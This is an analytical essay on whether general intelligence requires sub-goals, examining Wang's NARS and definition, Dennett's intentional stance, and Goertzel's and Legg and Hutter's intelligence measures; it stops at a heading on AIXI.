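# Whether General Intelligence Requires Sub-goals

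## What a sub-goal is, and what it would mean for one to be necessary

A sub-goal is a goal that a system adopts because it expects that achieving it will help achieve another goal. People form sub-goals constantly, and since the 1950s artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that form them too. In means-ends analysis, for instance, a program compares the present situation with the desired one and tries to remove a difference between them. It is more disputed whether a system must form sub-goals to count as generally intelligent. General intelligence is, roughly, competence across a wide and open-ended range of tasks, but researchers define it in quite different ways. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines it as achieving complex goals in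 complex environments. Neither definition mentions sub-goals, so if they are necessary, that must follow from the definition together with further facts.

A goal is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about. Suppose a person wants to make dinner but has no food in the kitchen, so they go to a shop for ingredients. Dinner is the original goal because the person starts with it rather than getting it from another goal. (Over a longer period, dinner is itself a means to not being hungry, so which goal counts as original depends partly on where the description begins.) Having the ingredients is a sub-goal that serves dinner, and being at the shop is a sub-goal that serves having the ingredients. Goal derivation is the process that takes the person from wanting ingredients, and believing that the shop sells them, to wanting to be at the shop.

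In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says a system derives goal B from goal A when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that solving B will lead, to some extent, to solving A. The system can then derive further goals from B, producing a tree that runs back to its original goals. Wang also distinguishes systems that generate their sub-goals from systems that merely have them. In what he calls an instinctive system, evolution or a programmer has fixed the derivations in advance, and the same need triggers the same routine each time. An intelligent system, on his account, derives goals afresh from its current situation and beliefs. For example, a navigation device would derive a goal if it registered a low tank and added a petrol station as a stop, but if the driver enters the stop, the device has only been given the goal.

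### Mere steps, attributed sub-goals and represented sub-goals

Whether general intelligence requires sub-goals depends on distinguishing sub-goals from mere steps. Wang writes that each step towards a goal is "conceptually a derivative goal", which is convenient shorthand but blurs this distinction. Someone walking to the shop passes a postbox, but passing it is a mere step because the walker is not trying to do it. Similarly, a stone rolling downhill passes the halfway point without having a sub-goal of getting there.

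An attributed sub-goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so makes its behaviour easy to predict, whatever is going on inside it. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of this practice in *True Believers* (1981). An observer can predict a system from its physical make-up, or by assuming that it works as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. The observer can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Under one of Dennett's rules, the observer also attributes to the system a desire for whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends, and these desires are sub-goals.

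Dennett did not think that this makes goals a matter of taste. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing one did not already know, but when the stance does give new predictions, its success is an objective fact about the system. He distinguished this claim from a further one, that the system contains internal states that match the attributed beliefs and desires roughly one for one. He expected some version of it to prove true of people, but thought this far from assured.

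Attributing a goal to a chess program can correctly predict its play even when the program has no such goal. Dennett once heard a designer remark that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program represented that aim. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described two ways this could happen. The program might consider its low-ranked pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, the program will turn to the queen too soon. Alternatively, good opponents might regularly create positions in which only the queen can protect the knights, so the tendency would depend as much on their play as on the program.

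A represented sub-goal, by contrast, is one that the system encodes in an internal state that guides its behaviour, so that altering the state would change the behaviour. This definition doesn't specify what makes a state encode a goal rather than something else. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes two properties of goals, offered as the motivation for most formal accounts and not as strict conditions. First, goals control rational behaviour. A person whose goal is to run the Boston marathon tends to do what makes that more likely. Second, goals combine with one another and with knowledge. If the runner adds the goal of avoiding injury, they continue their practice runs but lengthen them more gradually. If they then learn that stretching prevents injury, they add it to their routine. Psychologists use this second property to tell goals from habits. They train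 a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old spot with minimal further training, they take that as evidence that it represents a goal.

Abel and Ho's treatment of intermediate goals also shows why watching behaviour may not be enough. They model such goals as reward shaping, which adds extra rewards on the way to a distant one. A runner who hopes to finish in under four hours might add a daily reward for beating yesterday's time. They cite Ng and colleagues, who showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* equals γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is a score attached to each state and γ is the agent's discount factor. In effect, the runner must lose by backsliding what he gains by improving. Otherwise his best strategy is to improve, slip back and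 improve again for ever. An agent with intermediate goals of this form can therefore have exactly the same best behaviour as an agent with none, and an observer who sees only flawless performance cannot tell them apart.

An agent's failures can also mislead us about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that misses its target in a grid world while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. We have to know what the agent has internally encoded about the grid before we can judge what it was aiming at.

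### A thermostat, a route-finder and a shopper

A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 17°C starts a series of steps: a switch closes, the boiler fires, water circulates and the room warms. An observer who says the thermostat wants the boiler on because it wants the room warmer will predict correctly. The dial setting is even a represented goal in a thin sense, since turning the dial changes what the device does. But no state inside the thermostat encodes "boiler on" as something to achieve. If someone disconnects the boiler, the switch still closes and nothing further happens.

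Dennett would not draw a sharp line here. He imagines connecting the thermostat to more and more of the world, so that it can see when occupants are shivering and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, and he finds "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. This seems right, and it makes representing a sub-goal a matter of degree. A heating system that compares fuel dealers comes much closer to having the sub-goal of a full tank than a simple thermostat does to having the sub-goal of a lit boiler.

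A basic route-finding program searches outwards across a map from the starting point, records the shortest way to each junction, and on reaching the destination reads back the chain of junctions that led there. If the chain includes a bridge, reaching the bridge is not a sub-goal of the program, although a passenger may well say that the program is heading for it. If the road to the bridge were closed, a system with that sub-goal would look for another way to the bridge, whereas this program would compute a new route to the destination and may cross the river somewhere else. The stored list does steer the car, and changing an entry would change a turn, but that is not enough to make the entry a sub-goal. The program carries out each entry as an instruction and does not search for a way to achieve it. A program that first picks a motorway entrance, stores it and then searches for a way there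 does have a represented sub-goal.

Route-finders that learn are harder to classify. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained small neural networks to produce shortest paths through graphs of 8 and 15 nodes. When several paths were equally short, the networks slightly but consistently favoured those through nodes that lie on many other shortest paths, which are the nodes people tend to choose as sub-goals. They did so even though training had presented the equally short paths equally often and the networks did not explicitly compute any such preference when choosing. An observer could reasonably attribute sub-goals to these networks, but the preference does not establish that they represent any.

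The evidence for representation is better for the shopper. If the shop is shut, she tries another. If a neighbour turns up with a bag of vegetables, she drops the trip and still makes dinner. We would expect both reactions if a belief ties her sub-goal to its parent goal. Brain imaging also suggests that people represent sub-goals. *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues, 2016) found that people plan a subway journey as a series of lines and line changes instead of station by station, and that activity in parts of the frontal cortex rises with how demanding such a plan is to represent. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) used a delivery game in which the player collects a package and takes it to a customer. Sometimes the package jumps to a new place, which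 can change the distance to it without changing the length of the whole journey. Only a system that tracks the package as a target in its own right has reason to register such a jump as good or bad news, and three imaging studies found brain responses of this kind. Because the research recorded brain activity without altering it, it doesn't show that changing the signal would change what the person does.

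Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure a system's goals objectively, whether from its behaviour or from its internal workings. A mouse heading for cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its path may fit all of these equally well. The shopper, likewise, may be trying to reach the shop, to buy onions or simply to have onions. Internal workings are also hard to interpret, because different systems can realise the same goal in different ways. They also cite work on mice whose brain cells encode progress through a task rather than the goal itself. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a classifier trained on the raw connection weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned.

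That experiment is weak evidence against represented sub-goals in general. The networks only sorted data points, which doesn't require sub-goals, and nobody altered an internal state to see what would change. The problem of grain is more serious. Shutting the shop or supplying the vegetables narrows down the possible sub-goals, but any finding that a system has a particular one will hold only at some levels of description.

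### Policy and search

Much of the disagreement about sub-goals depends on the difference between following a policy and searching. A policy is a rule or network that maps what a system has observed to its next action. Search means trying out possible sequences of actions, in a model or on paper, before acting. A shopper who goes to the market because it is Saturday is following a policy, while one who first thinks through how the market, the corner shop and a takeaway would each turn out is searching. A policy may also include a search in the calculation that produces its action.

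Cummins gives an example in which both routes lead to the same act. An appliance will not start. The novice wants it to start, believes that an unplugged appliance won't, and derives the sub-goal of finding out whether it is plugged in. The expert just carries out a rule to check the plug if an appliance doesn't start. Only the novice has derived a goal. The expert is also quicker and makes different kinds of mistakes.

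Whether a system uses search or a policy does not determine whether it has sub-goals. The basic route-finder searches without ever setting a midway point as a target. A network trained as a policy may contain states that work just as a represented sub-goal would, and someone would have to examine the network's internal states to find out.

### Four readings of "necessary"

The claim that general intelligence requires sub-goals can mean at least four things, and evidence that defeats one of them may leave another standing.

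| Reading | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Having sub-goals is part of the definition of general intelligence | An argument that the definition is a poor one, for instance because it shuts out a system that is intelligent by every other standard |
| Any possible system that meets the definition must have sub-goals | A coherent description of one system that meets it without them, even if nobody could build it |
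| Any system with limited time, memory and knowledge must have them | A proof or a working example of a system that stays within such limits and meets the definition without them |
| Machines that people can build need them in practice | A working machine that meets the definition and in which careful inspection and intervention turn up no represented sub-goals |

A counterexample does little to refute the definitional reading, because someone defending that reading can always reply that the system in question is not intelligent. The two sides then have to argue about what the definition is for.

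The claim that any possible system needs sub-goals is much easier to challenge. In principle, a table could list the right action after every possible history of observations. This table is a pure policy, and a system that looks up its actions there derives no goals at all. Even if whoever filled in the table had to reason with sub-goals, that would make sub-goals necessary for producing such a system, which is a different claim. But the table is not a counterexample to the claim about systems with limited resources, because it would be far too large. With only two possible observations at each moment, histories of a hundred moments alone would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. To refute this second claim, a critic has to produce a compact system that works without sub-goals, while a defender needs an argument that the computation would exceed any realistic limit without them.

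The practical reading depends on engineering experience, and a single new design could overturn it. Repeated failure to build a capable machine without sub-goals supports it, but only to the extent that the attempts were varied and serious. A capable machine with sub-goals shows that they are compatible with general intelligence, and perhaps useful to it.

All four readings also depend on what counts as a sub-goal. If any step counts, then every system that does something complicated has sub-goals, and the claim is trivially true. The claim is nearly as trivial if sub-goals only have to be attributed to a system, since an observer can attribute them even to a thermostat. It becomes substantial if the system must represent its sub-goals, and most substantial if it must also derive them for itself.

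### The limits of the human example

People form sub-goals, and human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence that anyone has studied for long. But people also have bodies, childhoods and a need for sleep, and a single example cannot show which of its features general intelligence requires. Even if an experiment disabled sub-goal formation in people and left them unable to solve new problems, it would show only that human minds depend on sub-goals.

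Bakshi (2026) addresses this difficulty with a test in *What General Intelligence Requires*, a lawyer's attempt to list the requirements across several disciplines. A property counts as a requirement only if its absence would stop a system from meeting the working definition of general intelligence across some non-trivial class of domains. By this test, sub-goals are necessary only if a system without them would fall short of the definition, however unlike a human it might be.

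The answer then depends heavily on how general intelligence is defined. Bakshi defines it as the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies in any domain of tasks, "given sufficient time and information". Planning is difficult when those are short, but this definition assumes there is enough of both, so a slow machine that compared whole sequences of actions from start to finish might meet it. The same machine would probably not meet Wang's definition, which assumes that time and knowledge are always short.

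## Wang: intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang treats a shortage of time and knowledge as the normal condition of an intelligent system. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition he has used with small variations since the 1990s. For him, a system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. Whether a system is short of either therefore depends on the problem. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it has all the knowledge and resources it needs for long division.

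Three conditions make up the shortage. The system is finite, so it has to ration its roughly constant speed and memory. It works in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even when it is busy, and a solution loses value the longer it takes. It is also open to new tasks, so others can tell it or ask of it anything in a form it can register. Wang applies these conditions to a system's situation as a whole. Every system can do some tasks easily, but he does not think those tasks require intelligence.

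The openness condition makes this stricter than the "bounded rationality" of the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people make decisions with limited knowledge and computing power. Wang points out that a system with limited means could still get by if it accepted only tasks it already knew how to do, but an open system can't restrict its tasks in this way.

For Wang, adaptation means using past experience to predict the future and using limited resources to meet unlimited demands. Unlike evolution, it happens within the lifetime of a single system, and the attempt counts as adaptation even if it fails. Someone who leaves home early because traffic has been heavy all week has adapted, even if the road is empty that day.

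In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang words the definition slightly differently, as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". This version makes explicit that an intelligent system has goals but leaves open how the system finds the means to achieve them.

### Why the definition leaves sub-goals out

Wang judges definitions by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used in 1950 to choose a definition of probability: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A definition of intelligence would fail on similarity if it excluded an ordinary person or included a program for sorting lists. It would not be exact if it relied on vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". A fruitful definition helps people building AI decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. Wang wants simplicity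 because a simple concept is easier to use, and he hopes to identify a few essential features of intelligence from which many others follow.

That hope explains why Wang leaves sub-goals out of his definition, although he thinks every intelligent system derives them. He wants their necessity to follow from the definition. The claim that they are necessary then covers any system short of time, memory and knowledge, and a critic could refute it with a counterexample.

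Wang also accepts that the criteria conflict and that researchers weigh them differently. He calls his choice a working definition, which sets a goal for research, whereas a dictionary definition records how people use the word. In his view, someone who prefers another definition is studying something else rather than making a mistake.

### Instinctive and intelligent systems

Wang treats intelligence as the opposite of the fixed ability of an instinctive system, such as a conventional program or a simple animal. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he graphs problem-solving ability over time. An instinctive system's line is flat, however high it is, while a learning system's line slopes upwards, and the slope indicates its intelligence. On this account, a chess program that beats every human player but never improves has no intelligence, while a beginner who gets a little better each week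 has some.

Wang thinks an instinctive system will be more stable and more efficient than an intelligent one if the environment never changes or changes in a predictable cycle. If the environment changes completely unpredictably, neither instinct nor intelligence helps. Intelligence has the advantage between these extremes, where things change slowly enough for past experience to be some guide.

Wang allows sub-goals in instinctive systems too. A conventional program may call a subroutine to do part of a job, and the subroutine runs solely as part of the routine that called it. An intelligent system derives its sub-goals afresh, so the same goal can lead to different sub-goals on different occasions, including ones it has never had before. So finding sub-goals in a machine would not show that it is intelligent by Wang's standard. We would also need to know that the machine had derived them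 itself and would derive others if circumstances changed.

### The argument that derivation is necessary

Wang gives his argument in section 4.2 of *A General Theory of Intelligence*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless a goal is very simple, no single action will achieve it.
2. A system therefore usually achieves a goal through a sequence of steps.
3. Each step is conceptually a derived goal, a means to the goal from which the system derived it.
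4. So task derivation is necessary.

Wang uses "task" for any goal, question or new piece of information that a system has to process. He adds that original goals are especially likely to be complex. His examples are surviving, reproducing, serving people, and obeying Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. No system can satisfy any of these in one step.

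The premise about single actions is plausible, although the number of steps a goal takes depends partly on the system. In a draft of the textbook *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (2012) gives the example of a reasoning program with a built-in operation for multiplying numbers. That program can find a product in one action, while a program that could only add would need several. But nobody can build in a single action that secures survival, so this dependence on the system does not help a critic much.

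The inference from steps to goals is weaker. A step on the way to a goal need not itself be a goal, as the example of the walker who passes a postbox on the way to the shop shows. This gap is easy to miss in Wang's text because, as he explains, he uses "goal" in two senses. In the informal sense, a goal is any regularity inside a system that describes a stable state or a direction in which the system develops. In the technical sense he uses for his own program, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true.

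Calling every step a derived goal in the informal sense is nearly harmless, and it fits Wang's view that instinctive systems also have derived goals. But it shows only that systems with complex goals go through intermediate stages, which nobody disputes. To conclude that an intelligent system must represent its sub-goals, we need the technical sense. That conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that a goal takes several steps, because a system could have learned the right reaction to each stage as it comes up. In his account of how his program reasons, Wang gives a better reason for thinking that sub-goals are necessary, based on the shortage of resources.

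### How NARS derives a goal

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is the program that Wang designed to work under his three conditions. It runs by applying inference rules over and over, usually to two sentences at a time. In forward inference it combines two beliefs into a new belief. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says that a system with sufficient resources would need nothing else, because it could derive every conclusion its experience supports. NARS cannot afford that, so it also reasons backwards from what it wants, which limits its attention to relevant beliefs. (Soar, an older AI architecture, creates sub-goals when it lacks the knowledge to choose its next step.)

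When NARS has a goal A and a belief that B leads to A, it uses backward inference to derive B as a candidate goal. It can then repeat the process with B until it reaches a goal it can achieve directly with one of its operations.

Deriving B as a goal raises its desire-value, which measures how desirable B is in light of all the goals that NARS has considered. In the draft textbook, Wang defines the desire-value of an event S as the truth-value of the statement "S implies D", where D is the overall state that the system desires, a summary of its current goals. Other goals may raise or lower B's desire-value. NARS does not act on every derived goal, because doing so could wreck something more important. It pursues B only if the desire-value becomes high enough and the system believes that it has a way to achieve B.

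OpenNARS's *ProceduralExamples* (2010), the documentation for an open-source version of the program, describes a robot whose goal is to open a door. The robot starts with nine sentences, including the goal. Others state that the door will open if the robot holds the key, is at the door and performs the operation "open", that the key is on a desk, that the robot can reach an object if it is in the same place as whatever the object is on, and that going to a place will put it there. The robot isn't given the route, but reasons backwards to derive goals that it can achieve with its operations. It then carries out four operations: it goes to the desk, picks up the key, goes to the door and opens it.

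#### A worked example

A truth-value in NARS has two parts. Frequency, *f*, is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence, *c*, grows with the amount of evidence but never reaches 1, and a single observation gives a confidence of 0.5. In a simplified version of this case, the open door has a desire-value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩, with frequency first, and the robot's belief that holding the key leads to an open door has a truth-value of ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩.

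Since a desire-value is the truth-value of an implication, the robot can chain the two statements by deduction: holding the key leads to an open door, and an open door leads to the desired state. Wang's logic gives the truth-value of a deduced conclusion as

*f* = *f*₁*f*₂ and *c* = *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂.

Holding the key therefore gets a frequency of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and a confidence of 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. (Programs that implement NARS have used variants of this function for goals, so their figures may differ.)

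The robot then has to decide whether to pursue the candidate. Under Wang's decision-making rule, it does so if

*p*(*d* − 0.5) > *t*.

Here *d* is how desirable the robot expects the event to be, *p* is how plausible it believes it is that one of its operations would cause the event, and *t* is a fixed threshold for how cautious the system is. NARS calculates *d* and *p* from their pairs of numbers with the formula *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5. For holding the key, *d* is about 0.79. If the robot's belief that it can pick up the key is ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩, then *p* is 0.86. The result is 0.86 × 0.29, or about 0.25, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the robot adopts the sub-goal.

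In another OpenNARS example, the robot has a shortcut, which is to go to the door and break it. It prefers this plan at first because the plan is simpler, which gives the robot more confidence in it. When it realises that a broken door would violate another of its goals, it holds back unless it has some other strong motive. Suppose the robot's belief that breaking the door would open it has the value ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and the robot is as sure it can break the door as it is that it can pick up the key. Suppose also that the goal of an undamaged door counts against breaking it exactly as strongly as the goal of an open door counts in favour. NARS pools the evidence from both goals, which leaves a frequency of 0.5.

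| Candidate goal | Desire-value ⟨*f*, *c*⟩ | *d* | *p*(*d* − 0.5) | Pursued if *t* = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the key | ⟨0.9, 0.73⟩ | 0.79 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Break the door, counting only the goal of an open door | ⟨1, 0.81⟩ | 0.91 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Break the door, counting the goal of an undamaged door too | ⟨0.5, 0.90⟩ | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The same arithmetic shows that sub-goals weaken with each uncertain step away from the original goal, which tends to limit how long a chain of them can get. If the robot uses another belief of ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩ to derive the goal of being at the desk from the goal of holding the key, and is as sure as before that it can get there, the result drops to about 0.14. That is below the threshold, so the robot would not go to the desk for this reason alone. It would go if its beliefs were firmer, or if other goals also gave it a reason to be there.

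In his course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang contrasts this procedure with standard decision theory, which assumes that the agent already has probabilities and utilities. NARS has to work out from its own experience how plausible and desirable each event is.

#### What NARS shows about sub-goals

NARS clearly represents sub-goals. The desire-value of holding the key is a number stored in the system, and changing it can change what the robot does. The robot also derives this sub-goal itself and can drop a means that conflicts with another goal. NARS is therefore good evidence that a system can have sub-goals in the most demanding sense while working under Wang's conditions.

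However, the check against competing goals is only partial. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) argues that a generally intelligent system should always have several separately specified goals, some of them vague and only partly achievable. Because its resources are limited, the system cannot consider all of them at each decision or keep a full record of which goal it derived from which. Derived goals may then conflict with the original ones, a problem Wang calls goal alienation.

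NARS can also stop deriving sub-goals for a task once it has enough practice. In a variant of the door example, it forms a complete plan, estimates the plan's chance of success, and carries it out later when the goal comes up. Wang writes in the draft textbook that useful combinations of operations become skills, which the system can execute without deliberating at each step. A robot with such a skill could fetch the key and open the door by following a rule, much as Cummins's expert checks the plug. So even NARS most needs to derive sub-goals when a task is new.

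### A microbe that learns

Suppose that, during its lifetime, a microbe adjusts its internal tendency to turn or keep swimming straight according to which has recently led to food. It is finite, it has to act before it starves, and it may meet mixtures of chemicals that none of its ancestors met. On a natural reading of Wang's definition, this is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, although to a very low degree. But the microbe doesn't need an internal state that encodes anything as a means to food. Xu (2024), from Wang's department at Temple, defends a very similar definition in *What is Meant by AGI?* and accepts that a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn.

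Survival is the first of Wang's own examples of a complex goal, and the microbe survives through a long sequence of turns and straight runs, so its goals are not too simple for the argument to apply. It can do without sub-goals because each move depends only on present conditions and a learned tendency, and it never has to do something like fetch a key before it can eat. To get from the definition to sub-goals, Wang has to add that the system has complex goals whose steps depend on one another and come in combinations too new for a learned reaction to cover.

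Wang's texts suggest three replies. He would probably first agree that the microbe has a little intelligence. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he treats intelligence as a matter of degree and ranks one system above another if, other things being equal, it adapts faster, accepts more forms of input or uses its resources more efficiently. The microbe would rank near the bottom on at least the range of inputs. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that every system that meets the definition derives sub-goals with the weaker claim that more intelligent systems do.

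Wang could also argue that openness supplies the missing premise. A system that must accept any task it can register will eventually get one whose steps depend on one another and for which it has no ready-made response. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he writes that an adaptive system always faces new inputs of this kind and has to solve the problem when it appears. I see no flaw in the prediction that such tasks will arrive.

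But Wang defines adaptation as an attempt, so a system could tackle the locked door by trial and error, usually fail, and still be adapting. Openness means that a system without sub-goals will probably do badly at some tasks, which lowers its intelligence but not to zero.

The reply from limited resources is the most substantial. A system that cannot derive every conclusion has to concentrate on the relevant ones, and reasoning backwards from a goal is an obvious way to find them. Wang's account implies that a system with unlimited resources could do without backward inference, so he is not claiming that every possible intelligent system needs it. But a limited system could instead reason forwards selectively, guided by what has mattered in the past.

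NARS already does something like this. Wang attaches desire-values to concepts as well as events, so that the system can favour concepts about which it has strong feelings. He considers this kind of quick processing essential when resources are short. These feelings come from past goals, including derived ones, so NARS still uses sub-goals, but it shows that a system can direct its attention without deriving a new goal each time. Wang also says that NARS is not necessarily the only way to implement his definition. Limited resources are therefore a good reason for a system to derive sub-goals, but Wang has not shown that every alternative would require too many resources.

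### Proposals to change the definition

Several researchers have suggested changes to Wang's definition that would tie it more or less closely to sub-goals. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, goes furthest towards including them. He considers it undeniable that intelligence requires the ability to create sensible goals and manage them by reasoning. He argues that the physical world is too varied for anyone to work out in advance the right responses for even an hour's walk through a city and store them in a table. An intelligent agent therefore has to create new sequences of actions as it goes.

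Thórisson would define intelligence as "discretionarily constrained adaptation" under insufficient knowledge and resources. The agent, or someone else, can place arbitrary constraints on how it adapts, such as washing the dishes without breaking them or finishing them before noon. The agent must also be able to invent its own constraints. His example is someone who decides to grade student assignments in the morning to leave the afternoon free for writing. Grading by noon is a sub-goal in the ordinary sense, because the person adopts it to make time for writing. The need for sub-goals follows almost immediately from this definition, and the microbe no longer counts as intelligent.

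But this builds much of the conclusion into the definition. Thórisson's point about novelty supports the need for new behaviour, but the claim that new behaviour has to come from new goals needs a further argument. He also says that an agent's sub-goals may be "explicit or implicit". If an implicit sub-goal is one that only an observer ascribes, the requirement is much easier to meet.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, want Wang's definition to give more weight to the complexity of the tasks a system can perform. They note that an organism with simple goals in a stable environment can thrive on simple strategies, as nematode worms and some shellfish do. They think the definition rightly excludes these "Resilient Idiots" but may also exclude systems that we would call intelligent. One is the "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup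 mechanisms that it never runs short. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and a record of its own speed and direction. Another is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably get food or clothing without help.

Their proposal would make complex tasks part of the definition, so Wang would no longer have to add a premise about complex goals, and a composer writing a symphony plausibly does need sub-goals. But a Resilient Expert might handle complex tasks with mechanisms it already has, without ever deriving a new means. Crosby and Shevlin think we can reasonably imagine an expert like this in every domain. If they are right to call it intelligent, intelligence does not require deriving new means, even when the tasks are hard. Wang would presumably classify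 a system whose mechanisms never changed as instinctive, however impressive it was. The disagreement is then about whether intelligence is having an ability or acquiring it.

Xu tries to separate what researchers agree on from what they dispute. He defines general intelligence as adaptation to an open environment with limited computational resources, according to certain principles, and considers this almost equivalent to Wang's definition. Learning is part of the agreed core. The disputed principles include planning, reasoning and motivation, and Xu does not try to settle which of them belong in the definition. If none do, a neural network is intelligent in the weaker, non-general sense during training, because it is learning with limited resources, but a typical one stops being intelligent when training ends.

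Xu's distinction between intelligence and general intelligence also handles the microbe example better. General intelligence requires an open environment, where nobody has fixed the boundaries of the problems in advance, so a microbe that can learn only when to turn would be intelligent but not generally intelligent. But an open environment does not by itself require sub-goals either, since a system might adapt to it by learning reactions that carry over to new problems. On Xu's definition, anyone who thinks sub-goals are necessary has to show either that deriving them is one of the principles or that no limited system could learn such a wide range of tasks without them.

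## Goertzel: intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments

Goertzel defines intelligence by what a system achieves, unlike Wang, who defines it by the conditions under which a system adapts. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces Goertzel's definition, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", to his 1991 book *The Structure of Intelligence*. He has since turned the definition into mathematical measures that score any agent, and he has designed AI systems that he hopes would score well. Sub-goals are a prominent part of these designs, although the measures don't include them.

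### Universal intelligence

Goertzel's measures extend an earlier one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the essential features and expressed these in a formula that applies to any machine. The formula measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

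In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns indefinitely. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, or into probabilities for the next action. Legg and Hutter specify goals through rewards because a tester can't explain a task to an animal, or to a machine that may not understand language. One drawback they acknowledge is that the score then combines the ability to solve a task with the ability to work out what the task is.

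The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum Σ runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect from that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) therefore gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

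### Goertzel's two measures

People and practical AI systems are not universal in this sense, because they combine some generality with much specialisation. Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) proposed two measures that allow for this, and his long review, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), restated them.

Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, which hands out the rewards. Goertzel separates the two. For him a goal *g* is a function that assigns a reward to any history of interaction, and the agent receives its current goal as an input. An agent's pragmatic general intelligence is

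Π(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) · *γ*(*g*, *μ*) · *τ*(*g*, *μ*, *T*) · *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*),

where the sum runs over environments *μ*, goals *g* and periods of time *T*. The weight of an environment is *ν*(*μ*), and *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of a goal within that environment. The factor *τ* is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period as long as *T*, and 0 if it doesn't. (Nobody should judge an attempt to grow an oak after one afternoon.) *V* is the reward that the agent can expect for that goal during that period.

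Whoever applies the measure chooses the weights, and can give most of the weight to everyday human tasks. This makes the measure more realistic but less objective. Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, concede that the result always depends on who defines complexity. They suggest that much of intelligence may lie in finding the right language for modelling the world, and that optimising within a given language is mere "mathematical crunching" by comparison.

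Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also takes account of cost. Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into a single number, *Q*, and writes *η*(*Q*) for the probability that the agent uses *Q* units of resources on the goal in question. The formula becomes

Π_eff(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) · *γ*(*g*, *μ*) · *τ*(*g*, *μ*, *T*) · *η*(*Q*) · *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*) / *Q*,

with the sum now running over possible values of *Q* as well. An agent that does the same things with half the resources gets twice the score.

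Legg and Hutter object to this kind of addition, calling resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if every real system has them anyway, and wrong if some system could escape them, since that system would be no less intelligent. Goertzel (2012) takes the opposite view in *CogPrime*, an overview of his design for a general AI system. He calls efficiency "the essence of real-world AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because Hutter had shown that a trivially simple program can reach any level of intelligence if the computing resources it uses don't matter.

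None of these formulas has a term for how an agent achieves its goals. Goertzel's notation lets the agent write to an internal memory at each step, and it could store a sub-goal there, but this would improve its score only if it increased the agent's rewards or reduced the resources it used. The formulas also cover only goals that someone gives the agent. If a tester added "hold the key" to the list, it would be another given goal, not one the agent had derived from wanting to open a door.

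### How AIXI chooses an action

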